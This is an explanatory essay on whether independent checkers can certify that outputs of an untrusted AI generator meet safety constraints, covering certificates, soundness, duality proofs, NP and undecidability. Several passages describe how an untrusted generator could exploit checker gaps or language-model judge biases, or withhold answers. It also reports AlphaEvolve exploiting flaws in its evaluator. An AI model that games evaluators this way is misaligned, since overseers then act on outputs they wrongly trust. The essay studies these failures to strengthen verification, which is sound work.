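# Can a Checker Certify That an AI's Output Meets a Safety Constraint?

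## What it means to certify an AI output

Certifying an AI output means establishing, by a check that does not rely on the AI system, that the output meets a constraint people fixed in advance. The output might be a mathematical proof, a computer program, a hospital rota or a plan of action. The AI system that produces it is the generator. The checker (many computer scientists write "verifier") accepts or rejects the output, and can be an ordinary program, a language model or a person. The specification is the constraint, stated precisely enough for the checker to apply. Often the generator also supplies a certificate, which is extra data that makes the check quick and means the checker doesn't need to know where the output came from.

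The idea is older than modern AI. A program's user usually has no way to know whether a bug has made an answer wrong. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred algorithms that address this by returning a "witness" with each answer. A separate checker examines the input, answer and witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct.

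One of their examples amounts to a seating problem. A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who are feuding sit together. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the host has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also gives a seating plan. If it answers no, it gives a ring of feuds with an odd number of people, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Ann. People around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can check either answer by hand without knowing how the program found it, or even knowing the theorem that such a ring exists whenever no seating works. If the witness (the plan or the ring) fails the check, the answer may still be right, but the host can't tell and rejects both.

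### Leaving the AI unexamined

Another approach is to verify the AI system itself. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes this approach and its obstacles, drawing on formal methods, the field that states requirements mathematically and proves that systems meet them. Formal methods have succeeded with systems whose workings engineers know exactly, such as a C program or a circuit. A neural network is harder to verify because it has a huge number of parameters, may behave randomly, and may keep changing as it learns.

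Checking the output avoids all of this. A valid seating plan is valid whether the program that produced it was brilliant, broken or malicious. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks this arrangement suits language models especially well. They are good at proposing proofs but make mistakes, and a proof checker with no AI in it rejects the incorrect proofs, so the mistakes only waste time and computing power. He quotes a funding call from ARIA, a British research agency: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

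That slogan assumes that the checker works correctly. Even then, acceptance covers only one output and one constraint, so we can't infer anything from it about the next output from the same system or about features of this output that the specification leaves out.

### Soundness before completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the specification. A doorman who admits only people whose passports prove they are over eighteen is sound as long as the passports are genuine, though he also turns away adults who left their passports at home. A checker is complete if it accepts every output that meets the specification. A lost-property clerk who hands a suitcase to anyone who can name its colour is complete, because he never turns away the rightful owner, but he will sometimes give a suitcase to a thief, which is a false pass.

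*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines soundness formally for computer programs. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts program $y$ for specification $x$, and 0 if it rejects. The checker is sound if $v(x,y)=1$ implies that $y$ meets $x$. It is complete if the converse holds, so that $v(x,y)=1$ whenever $y$ meets $x$.

A safety check needs soundness first because a false pass is worse than a wrong rejection. After a wrong rejection, the generator can try again or people can go without the output. After a false pass, people act on a bad output. An untrusted generator increases this risk because it can submit many candidates. If a checker passes each bad output with an independent probability of one in a thousand, a generator that submits a thousand bad outputs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A generator that has learned the checker's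 weakness may need only one attempt.

Wilf and colleagues offer some evidence that filtering training data with a sound checker improves a model. They had a language model write programs for Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against formal specifications, and trained the model further only on programs that Verus accepted. When they trained on all the programs instead, the model's single-attempt success rate on one benchmark fell from about 66% to 32%. Verus is sound relative to the specification but incomplete, so it rejects some correct programs. Wilf and colleagues therefore chose a training method that learns only from accepted programs, since one that also penalised rejected programs would sometimes have penalised correct ones.

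Completeness still matters, because a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Donaldson's own tool GPUVerify shows how a checker can lose completeness. It tries to prove that programs for graphics processors contain no data races, in which two threads access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Thousands of threads are too many to analyse, so the tool analyses an arbitrary pair and assumes very little about what the others do to shared memory. It therefore raises false alarms on programs whose safety depends on values that other threads wrote, and Donaldson recalls that users could not at first glance tell a false alarm from a real bug.

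Better engineering can reduce such losses but can't eliminate them. For software with unbounded memory, most interesting properties are undecidable, meaning that no program can settle them correctly in every case. A checker that always returns a verdict and never accepts a bad program must therefore reject some good ones.

### A certificate is a conditional statement

Formal verification takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to verify, which Seshia and colleagues label $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$. The verifier outputs yes or no, depending on whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$. A no typically comes with an example of the failure, and some tools attach a proof to a yes. In their driving example, $S$ models the vehicle, $E$ models the traffic and people around it, and $\Phi$ requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves.

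When a checker checks an AI's output, the output is $S$. Suppose an AI draws up a rota for nurses. The rota is $S$, and the hospital's staff list, with its contracts and holidays, is $E$. The property $\Phi$ might be that every ward has two nurses at all hours and every nurse gets eleven hours off between shifts. A short program can check this almost instantly. But if a nurse resigned on Friday and the staff list doesn't show it, the program will accept a rota that leaves a ward short, even though it works as designed. It will also accept an unsafe rota if whoever wrote $\Phi$ forgot that one of the two nurses must be qualified to give intravenous drugs.

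In AI safety, the mathematical form of $E$ is usually called a world model. A proof in pure mathematics doesn't need one, but certifying a plan that acts on hospitals or power grids depends heavily on the world model, and researchers disagree about how good such models can become. One way to handle uncertainty is to let $E$ include more behaviour than is really possible. A yes from the checker is then still trustworthy, but there are more false alarms, and Seshia and colleagues expect that in rush-hour traffic there would be too many for the method to be usable.

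Every certificate establishes that an output meets a constraint if the specification captures what people meant, the world model is accurate, and the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the checker's acceptance to be valid, including the checker and the software that feeds it. The check does not establish these three assumptions, so people have to support them by review, testing, measurement, or another certificate, which has its own assumptions.

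*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) states the conditions on which its certificates depend. In the system it describes, AI agents write all the proofs and code, and no human reviews either. A human reviews the specifications, which the system then freezes so that the agents can't change them. A result of "certified" means that the property holds for the input as a trusted program read it, relative to the frozen specification, and assuming that the trusted components on a published list are sound. A result of "not certified" implies nothing about whether the property holds, so a wrong rejection reduces coverage but doesn't affect soundness.

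Accepting proofs that nobody has read is reasonable to the extent that the proof checker is sound, because a sound checker rejects bad proofs. Philipp says plainly that freezing a specification protects it against tampering but does not help if the specification was already wrong when he froze it.

### Programs, proof checkers and language models

The simplest checker is an ordinary program that tests a condition. If the constraint is a finite list of conditions on one output, as with the rota, the program can test them all. Checking is harder when the output is itself a program, because the constraint then covers every input that program might receive, and a test run can try only some of them. Wilf and colleagues contrast three tests of a sorting routine, each on one short list, with a formal guarantee that covers every list. A routine that passes all three tests could still sort other lists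 incorrectly.

*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) notes that executable checkers are reliable but often limited in what they can check, while language models can judge far more but make more errors. It uses a language model to write many small Python checks, then searches for a compact set whose joint approval best matches a collection of labelled outputs. This lets ordinary programs check more, but the chosen set can miss whatever the labelled examples miss, so its approval is closer to a good test result than to a guarantee.

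A proof checker can verify claims about every case at once. The generator supplies a formal proof, and the checker, usually part of a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. One drawback is the work of writing the proof. Donaldson cites seL4, an operating-system core whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, written before language models could help.

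Someone also has to write the formal statement before there is anything to prove. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines schemes in which a language model writes both the statements and the proofs. The proof assistant's kernel, the small part that does the final check, certifies only the proofs, and the statements remain the model's own declarations. The paper also argues that fact-checking, medical diagnosis and legal analysis have no formally decidable core. If so, a proof checker could at best cover some formal rules within those fields.

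A language model used as a checker needs no formal statement or proof. It can read a plan and a question in plain English, such as whether the plan puts patients at risk, and give a verdict. But its verdicts come with no guarantee of soundness or completeness. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones.

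*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers judge model-based checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures. Language models that act as judges favour some answers for their position or length, or because the judge wrote them itself. Favouring its own answers makes the judge's verdict depend on who produced the output, which certification is supposed to prevent. An untrusted generator could exploit any of these biases, and a good average score on ordinary answers doesn't limit the chance that it gets a false claim passed. The paper therefore requires that, where the goal is a guarantee, a language model's chance of passing a false claim must have an upper limit that holds whatever strategy the generator follows.

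### The question as a forum reader put it

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), a LessWrong post from March 2024, discusses how to get useful answers from a powerful optimising system that nobody has reason to trust. A reader asked in the comments which optimisation problems people can specify well enough for a formal proof checker to tell whether an answer satisfices, meaning that it meets a stated threshold, whether or not a better answer exists. This is a weaker claim than optimality, which also depends on every rival answer and so is much harder to check by inspection.

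The reader also asked whether solving problems of this kind "can save the world". They leaned towards yes, with some doubt, and gave the example of research that would allow brain augmentation. Another commenter thought a machine-checked proof of a theorem was fairly safe to request from such a system, but did not expect formal proofs to change the world's prospects.

Fischer agreed that the approach helps only as far as validating an answer is easier than generating it. But he thought the validator could be any program that people can run, not just a proof checker. Even a very slow program such as a large language model would do, provided people can convey the goal to the generator, for instance in a written prompt. This greatly enlarges the set of problems the system could be given. It also changes how far an acceptance can be trusted, because when the validator is a language model, the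 trusted base includes a neural network that may be much like the generator.

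## Which optimisation problems a machine can check

To answer the forum reader's question, we first need a precise way to state an optimisation problem. It takes a set $O$ of possible outputs, a feasibility condition that an output must meet to be usable at all, an objective $f$ that gives each output a number, and a threshold $c$. If lower numbers are better, as with a cost, the satisficing set is

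$$S=\{x\in O : x\text{ is feasible and } f(x)\le c\}.$$

An output satisfices if it belongs to $S$.

A program can check membership if it can decide, in a time people are willing to wait, whether an output is feasible and whether $f(x)\le c$. It doesn't need the exact value of $f(x)$. Suppose $f(x)$ includes a square root whose decimals never end. If the program has calculated that $f(x)$ lies between 79.9 and 80.1, it can safely accept a feasible output when $c=85$. When $c=80$, it would have to calculate more digits or, to stay sound, reject the output.

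Outputs also need a finite written form, such as a list of fractions, and the checker needs its own copy of the data. If the generator supplied the prices as well as the schedule, it could supply prices that make its schedule look cheap.

### A pumping schedule

A tank currently contains 50 m³ of water, and customers will use 30 m³ an hour for the next three hours. A pump can add up to 40 m³ an hour, and the tank must contain between 20 and 90 m³ at the end of each hour. Water costs 1 per m³ in the first hour, 3 in the second and 2 in the third. The operators will accept any pumping schedule that costs 85 or less.

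An output here is a list of three fractions, the amounts to pump in each hour. Suppose the generator proposes (40, 0, 20). The checker works through it hour by hour:

| Hour | Pumped (m³) | Level at the end (m³) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 + 40 − 30 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 + 0 − 30 = 30 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 + 20 − 30 = 20 | 20 × 2 = 40 |

Every amount is between 0 and 40, every level is between 20 and 90, and the total cost is 80, so the schedule is in $S$. The schedule (35, 0, 25) is also in $S$ and costs exactly 85. The schedule (20, 20, 20) is feasible, but it costs 120, which is too much for it to be in $S$.

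The checker needs every condition, even those that seem obvious. Without the rule that pumping can't be negative, it would accept (40, −10, 30). That schedule keeps the tank within its limits, and it costs only 70 because the −10 counts as selling 10 m³ back at the second hour's high price.

### Proving that nothing is cheaper

None of this required knowing the cheapest schedule. Suppose the generator's output also includes the claim that no feasible schedule costs less than 80. The checker can't test this by trying every feasible schedule, because the pump can deliver any fraction of a cubic metre and so there are infinitely many of them.

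It can follow a short argument, though. The tank starts with 50 m³, loses 90 and must end with at least 20, so the pump has to add at least 60 in total. Write $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the amounts pumped. Then

$$x_1+3x_2+2x_3 \;=\; 2(x_1+x_2+x_3)-x_1+x_2 \;\ge\; 2\times 60-1\times 40+0 \;=\; 80.$$

The inequality holds because the total is at least 60, $x_1$ is at most 40 and $x_2$ is at least 0. The schedule that costs 80 is therefore the cheapest possible.

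The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. The proof counts the rule about total pumping twice and the rule about the pump's capacity in the first hour once. To check the multipliers, a program confirms that the value calculated from them for each hour's water is no more than its price. In the first hour the value is 2 − 1 = 1 and the price is 1. In the second the value is 2 and the price is 3, and in the third both are 2.

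A generator can't get a false bound accepted by choosing bad multipliers. The multipliers 3 and 2 would give a bound of 3 × 60 − 2 × 40 = 100, which is false, but the program would reject them because they assign the third hour's water a value of 3 when it costs 2. The program would accept the multipliers 1 and 0, which give a bound of 60 that is true but less useful.

The multipliers also measure how the minimum cost changes when a constraint changes. If the tank had to end with one more cubic metre, the cost would rise by 2, because the pump is already at full capacity in the cheap first hour and the extra water would have to be pumped in the third. If the pump could deliver one more cubic metre in the first hour, the cost would fall by 1.

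Problems like this, where the objective and all the conditions are linear, are called linear programs. Let $p$ be the list of prices, and write the conditions as $Ax\ge b$ and $x\ge 0$. If the multipliers $y$ are non-negative and satisfy $A^{T}y\le p$, then for every feasible $x$

$$p^{T}x\;\ge\;y^{T}Ax\;\ge\;y^{T}b.$$

Weak duality means that any valid multipliers give a lower bound on the cost. If a linear program has an optimal solution, strong duality guarantees that some multipliers give a bound equal to that solution's cost. The solution and those multipliers together form a complete certificate.

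*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for solutions that are only nearly optimal. Its certificate is a feasible solution and a set of valid multipliers whose values differ by at most $\delta$, which the user chooses. For example, the schedule (40, 0, 22) costs 84. With the multipliers 2 and 1, a checker can confirm that this is at most 4 more than the cheapest schedule, even if nobody has found the cheapest one.

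Lower bounds are also useful for satisficing. If the people in charge had set the threshold at 75, $S$ would be empty and an honest generator would have nothing to return. But an untrusted generator that returns nothing might have failed to find a schedule that meets the threshold, or might be withholding one. The multipliers rule out both possibilities by proving that no schedule costs 75 or less.

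### Whole numbers, and proofs that no solution exists

Certificates get harder to produce when some quantities have to be whole numbers. Suppose the pump can only be on or off, so each hour it adds either 0 or 40 m³. The cheapest schedule now runs the pump in the first and third hours and costs 120, but the multipliers still give a lower bound of only 80.

Rounding up the running time closes the gap. Adding 60 m³ at 40 m³ an hour takes 1.5 hours, but the pump now runs for whole hours, so it must run for at least two. It therefore adds at least 80 m³, and 2 × 80 − 40 = 120.

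*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) presents a certificate format in which each line adds up earlier lines with multipliers, rounds an earlier line, splits the problem into cases, or recombines those cases. A checker goes through the lines in order and needs no information about how the solver works. Cheung and colleagues warn that problems with whole-number variables may have no short certificate, so the proof that a solution is best can be far longer than the solution.

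Programs that return evidence with each answer, like the one for the seating problem, are called certifying algorithms. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the example of an extended version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 84 and 60, it returns 12 along with the numbers 3 and −4. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left side of that equation, so it divides 12 and can't be larger, which makes 12 the optimum.

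When a problem has finitely many possible answers, people can often turn the question "is there anything better than this?" into a formula in logic. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true. If the formula has a solution, a checker can test it directly. If it has none, the checker needs a proof. Philipp gives an example with two statements, $x$ and $y$:

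1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

If $x$ is false, clause 1 requires $y$ to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. So $x$ must be true, and the proof adds "$x$" as clause 5. With $x$ true, clause 3 requires $y$ to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so the formula has no solution. The proof lists the clauses to use at each step (1 and 2, then 5, 3 and 4), so the checker never has to search for them.

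*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a proof format with these hints, so that a small program proved correct could do the final check. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking such proofs now takes less time than finding them with CaDiCaL, a widely used solver.

*Happy Ending* (2024) used the method to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. As the solver ran, it sent its proof to a formally verified checker, so nobody had to store the proof. The check covered only the formulas, so the researchers also had to confirm that their cases covered every arrangement of the points.

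Without a certificate, people have to trust the solver when it reports that no better solution exists. Philipp found that clasp, a solver for a related kind of logic problem, reported "optimum found" for a solution with cost (1, 2) when one with cost (1, −2) was available. The fault affected only programs with an unusual kind of rule, but a user who encountered it would have had no certificate to check.

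### Why the check needs exact arithmetic

Computers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep about sixteen significant digits and round off the rest. Solvers therefore treat a condition as met if it holds to within a small tolerance. This is a problem because the best solutions tend to lie exactly at the limits. For example, the cheapest pumping schedule leaves the tank at exactly 20 m³, but a solver might return one that ends at 19.9999999 m³. That schedule isn't in $S$, even though the shortfall doesn't matter in practice.

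A wrong report that no solution exists can do more damage than a wrong solution, because there is no solution to check. *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026) describes an exhaustive search for the smallest example of this gap, which arises in load-balancing theory. Anyone can check the solutions the search stored, but its "infeasible" reports came with no evidence. A single false one could have hidden a smaller example, so the search repeated every such decision in exact fractions.

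Cheung and colleagues mention circuit verification problems on which solvers have returned incorrect results. A wrong "no solution" for such a problem could let a faulty circuit pass.

Solving problems in exact fractions is slow. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) cites a slowdown of about 8.1 times for one exact integer-programming solver. Many systems therefore use a fast floating-point solver to propose an answer and exact arithmetic only to check or repair it. *NeuralCert* (2026) does this for upper bounds on the size of error-correcting codes. It rounds the solver's multipliers to fractions, corrects any that rounding made invalid, and checks every condition exactly.

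The correction weakens the bound slightly but keeps it true. In the tank example, the multipliers 1.999 and 1 are also valid and prove that every schedule costs at least 79.94. So the check has to be exact, but the multipliers don't have to be optimal.

A checker can also use floating-point numbers safely if it requires every condition to hold by more than the largest possible rounding error, as *Erdős' minimum overlap problem* (2022) does. For one of the paper's conditions, that error was below $10^{-13}$, so the requirement made the condition only slightly stricter.

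### From theorems to refrigerators

These methods all assume that someone has written down $O$, the feasibility condition and $f$. Fields vary a lot in how much of what people want can be written this way.

A machine can check answers to almost all optimisation problems in mathematics. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems, with a checking program for each. Some require an object with certain properties, or one that beats the best published result, and a program can check these answers completely. Others require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The program accepts a formula that matches up to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, each found three new results in the collection.

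The vast majority of open problems, however, call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They also note that a program can confirm that an object works but can't help when no such object exists. Another collection of open problems, which relies on such programs, estimates that 10–40% of its problems may have no solution of the required form.

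Adamczewski and Bloom gathered 68 open conjectures stated in Lean, 50 of them from an existing public library, and asked AI systems to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so that a false conjecture would also have a checkable answer. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and four other models resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

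In mathematics, the main thing a machine check leaves out is whether a result matters. Adamczewski and Bloom chose conjectures for their interest and difficulty, but they say that a proof may still be a small variation on known methods, and that experts may need time to tell.

In combinatorial search problems, such as rotas, routes and packings, the answer is an arrangement of parts. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses the example of placing circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that the circles fit and add up their radii. This check doesn't show whether a better packing exists, and for many problems of this kind nobody has a certificate that a solution is the best possible. If the arrangement will be used in practice, the check also misses anything missing from the data,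 such as the resignation of a nurse on the rota.

Several AI systems now search for such arrangements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses language models to write variations on the better ones, and scores each variation with an evaluator that the user supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 67 problems, in which AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

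AlphaEvolve's successes bounded the answer to each problem from only one side. For example, one problem asks for the largest constant that makes an inequality true for every non-negative function. A single function can show that the constant is no higher than a certain value, and AlphaEvolve can search for such functions. Showing that the constant is at least some value requires a proof about all non-negative functions, just as showing that no schedule costs less than 80 required an argument about all schedules.

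Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got proofs from other AI systems. When AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, Deep Think wrote a proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. This worked in three dimensions, but in four the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

People can often specify exactly what a program must do, but certifying that it does so for every input takes a proof, as with the sorting routine. Speed is easier to score but harder to specify exactly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that computes on encrypted data on Google's AI chips. An evaluator compiled and scored each candidate, and the system kept only high-scoring programs that were correct. The score measures how fast a program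 ran on certain inputs and a certain chip. Whether "correct" means proved or only tested depends on the evaluator, and properties that nobody specified, such as whether the program leaks a secret through its timing, are not checked.

For an engineering design, the checker often has to run a simulation. It can then certify that the design met the constraint in the simulation, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything the simulation leaves out. In the tank example, the checker can miss a violation simply because it looks at the level only at the end of each hour. The third hour starts with 30 m³. If the pump stays off for the first half of that hour, the level falls to 15 m³. If it then runs at full capacity for the second half, the tank ends the hour at 20 m³ and the checker accepts the schedule, although the tank was below its minimum for part of the hour.

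A strong optimiser will find gaps like this without any intention to deceive. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator. In some cases, the evaluator tested a condition, such as a function always being positive, only at selected points. In the tank example, checking the lowest level within each hour closes the gap. A simulation of a bridge or an engine has many more places between its calculated points where something can go wrong.

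Predictions scored on past data have a similar weakness. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* treats both circle packing and predicting molecules' properties as problems with an automatic score. But the score for molecules measures agreement with known answers, so it certifies nothing about a new molecule. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack any easy, clear way to evaluate results.

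A machine cannot check whether an output meets a goal that nobody can write as a formula. Someone who wants a good refrigerator can check its width, price and energy use. If they could also write a function that scored any refrigerator by how happy they would be with it, a computer could score every model on sale in under a second. The difficulty is that nobody has written that function, not that computers are too slow, so a generator can meet all the written conditions and still recommend a refrigerator with badly placed shelves.

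Choosing a good policy has the same problem on a larger scale. A program can check that a housing plan stays within its budget and builds enough homes on paper. The check leaves out whether people will want to live in the homes and how much weight tenants' interests should have against owners'.

Which problems a machine can check may change as people work out what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints before their scoring reliably led it to valid solutions. It took this long even though people could turn these problems into a program.

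When people can't write $f$, they can train a model to imitate it, but the imitation may fail once an optimiser works against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this on small programming tasks where running the programs gave their true score. One checker ran the candidates, and another, trained on 1,000 scored programs, judged them by surface features. With a single candidate, both selected programs with an average true score of 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, the checker that ran the programs reached 0.83. The trained checker did best at about 512 candidates, but adding more made its choices worse, and its score had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. This checker was deliberately simple, and in a larger test its results levelled off.

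Brain augmentation, the forum reader's example, would involve every kind of problem in this list. A machine could check a theorem about how to decode nerve signals, a chip layout against the manufacturer's rules, or an implant's temperature in a simulation. Finding out whether the implant improves anyone's thinking would require trials on people.

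## When checking is easier than generating

As Fischer said, checking an untrusted AI's output helps only if it is easier than producing the output. For many problems it is far easier, and computer scientists have precisely defined one large class of these problems.

### Answers with short certificates

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 needs twenty-three attempts if they try the prime numbers in order, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking the factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this.

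The class NP makes the idea exact. It consists of yes-or-no questions, so the factoring problem has to become something like "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The answer is yes, and 83 is a certificate. In general, a type of question belongs to NP if there is a checking program $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every question $x$ of that type,

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w|\le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1.$$

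Here $w$ is the certificate, and $|x|$ and $|w|$ are lengths in characters. The running time of $V$ must also stay below a polynomial in $|x|$. With a polynomial such as $n^3$, doubling the length of the question multiplies the work by eight. Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes $2^n$ attempts, so adding one switch doubles the work.

The definition makes $V$ sound, meaning that no certificate can make it accept when the true answer is no, and complete, meaning that some certificate makes it accept whenever the answer is yes. For example, the question of whether any rota meets all of a hospital's rules is in NP because a rota that meets them serves as the certificate.

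The class P consists of the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some questions have answers that take far more work to find than to check.

### Claims that no bad case exists

Suppose a factory's control panel has 60 on-off switches, connected by complicated wiring to two valves that must never be open together. A generator that claims the panel is dangerous can prove it by giving one setting of the switches that opens both valves. The checker only has to trace the wiring for that setting.

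If the generator's answer is that the panel is safe, there is no such setting to check. The answer covers all $2^{60}$ settings, more than a billion billion, and a computer that tried a billion every second would take about 36 years to get through them.

The question "is this panel dangerous?" is in NP, so "is this panel safe?" is in co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most computer scientists also believe that NP and co-NP are different. If so, for any proof format, some safe panels have no short proof of safety. Safety claims often have the same form as "this panel is safe", such as the claim that no input crashes the program or that no sequence of events empties the tank.

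Some claims about all cases are still easy to certify. The rule that every nurse gets eleven hours off covers a short list of shifts, so a program can check them all. In the tank example, two multipliers were enough to prove that none of infinitely many schedules cost less than 80. A prime factorization can also prove that a number has no factors in a given range. Because 8,051 is 83 × 97 and both of those numbers are prime, it has no factor between 2 and 80.

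A designer can also make a panel's safety easy to prove. If one valve opens only when switch 1 is up, and the other only when switch 1 is down, they can never be open together, whatever the other 59 switches do. The people who commission the panel can therefore ask the generator for a design whose safety has a short proof, so they don't need a checker that can judge every possible panel.

### Writing a program that halts

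In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who think verification is generally easier than generation are generalising from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that it is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but impossible to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

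An article in Scientific American gives a short proof that no program can always tell whether a program halts. Suppose such a program $H$ existed. Someone could use it to write an $N$-bit program $P$ that lists every program of up to $100N$ bits, uses $H$ to discard those that never halt, runs the rest and collects their outputs. $P$ then prints the smallest positive integer that isn't among those outputs and halts. No program of $100N$ bits or fewer can print that integer, but $P$ has only $N$ bits and prints it. This contradiction shows that $H$ can't exist.

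Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied in the comments that a checker can reject cases it is unsure about. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can accept one of twelve inches and reject one of 6.0000001 inches. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that might not. The impossibility proof concerns a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. Another commenter pointed out that a checker could accept only programs that contain no loops and no functions that call themselves. This checker would accept only programs that halt, including Wentworth's trivial example, but it would reject most useful software.

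The generator can also supply a proof. A commenter argued that the generator in Wentworth's example never supported its claim that the program halts, and that the checker could send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow.

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder until it reaches 0. For 84 and 60, the remainders are 24, 12 and 0. The method stops for every pair of positive whole numbers, and the proof is short: each remainder is smaller than the one before and can't go below 0. A checker given only the program would have to find this proof itself.

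For some other programs, nobody has found a proof that they always stop. One such program starts from a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 27 it takes 111 steps. Whether it stops from every starting number is the Collatz problem, which has been unsolved for decades. To get such a program accepted, a generator can add a counter that stops it after a million steps. It is then easy to prove that the program stops, but it may do so before it reaches 1.

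Another commenter offered what he thought was a better counterexample. A generator can multiply two large primes and announce only the product, which is called a semiprime. To confirm that the number is a semiprime, a checker would have to factor it. But this is hard only because the generator has withheld the primes. If the rules require the generator to hand them over, the checker only has to multiply them and quickly test that each is prime.

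A language model can write a correct program without a proof that the program is correct. A checker that requires proofs must then reject the program until someone finds one.

### Rice's theorem and what a proof changes

The halting problem is one example of a wider limit. A semantic property of a program concerns what the program does when it runs, such as returning the square of its input, rather than how its text looks, such as having fewer than 100 lines. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

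The proof in Wikipedia's article *Rice's theorem* uses squaring as an example. Suppose a program $Q$ could always determine whether a program computes squares. To find out whether some program $a$ halts on an input $i$, we can write a new program $t$ that runs $a$ on $i$, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. Then $t$ computes squares if $a$ halts on $i$, and otherwise never returns anything. Running $Q$ on $t$ would therefore determine whether $a$ halts on $i$, which no program can do in general.

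The theorem applies to a checker that receives only the program. If the generator also supplies a proof that the program computes squares, the checker only has to decide whether the proof is valid. It can always do this, because the proof has finitely many steps and each must follow a fixed rule. The checker remains sound if the rules are sound, but it also remains incomplete, because some programs that compute squares have no proof under those rules.

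Incompleteness limits checkers more for some claims than for others. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes can serve as a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see it stop, though the number may be too large for this to be practical. But no sound set of rules can prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If one could, a computer could run any program while searching through all possible proofs that it never halts. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, so the computer could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

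This matters for safety because many claims that no bad case exists amount to claims that a search never halts. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a programmer who reviews a rewritten function and wants to know whether it gives the same results as the old one on every input. A program could compare the two functions on one input after another and stop at the first difference. If there are infinitely many inputs, the rewrite is safe exactly when that program runs forever. No general method can decide this for every pair of functions, but someone who rewrites the function in small steps, each of which provably preserves the results, can supply a proof with the rewrite.

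### Is evaluation usually easier in practice?

The halting example led to an argument about how far people can delegate work to AI systems they don't trust. Christiano argues from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and most people can tell whether software is useful to them even though they could never have written it.

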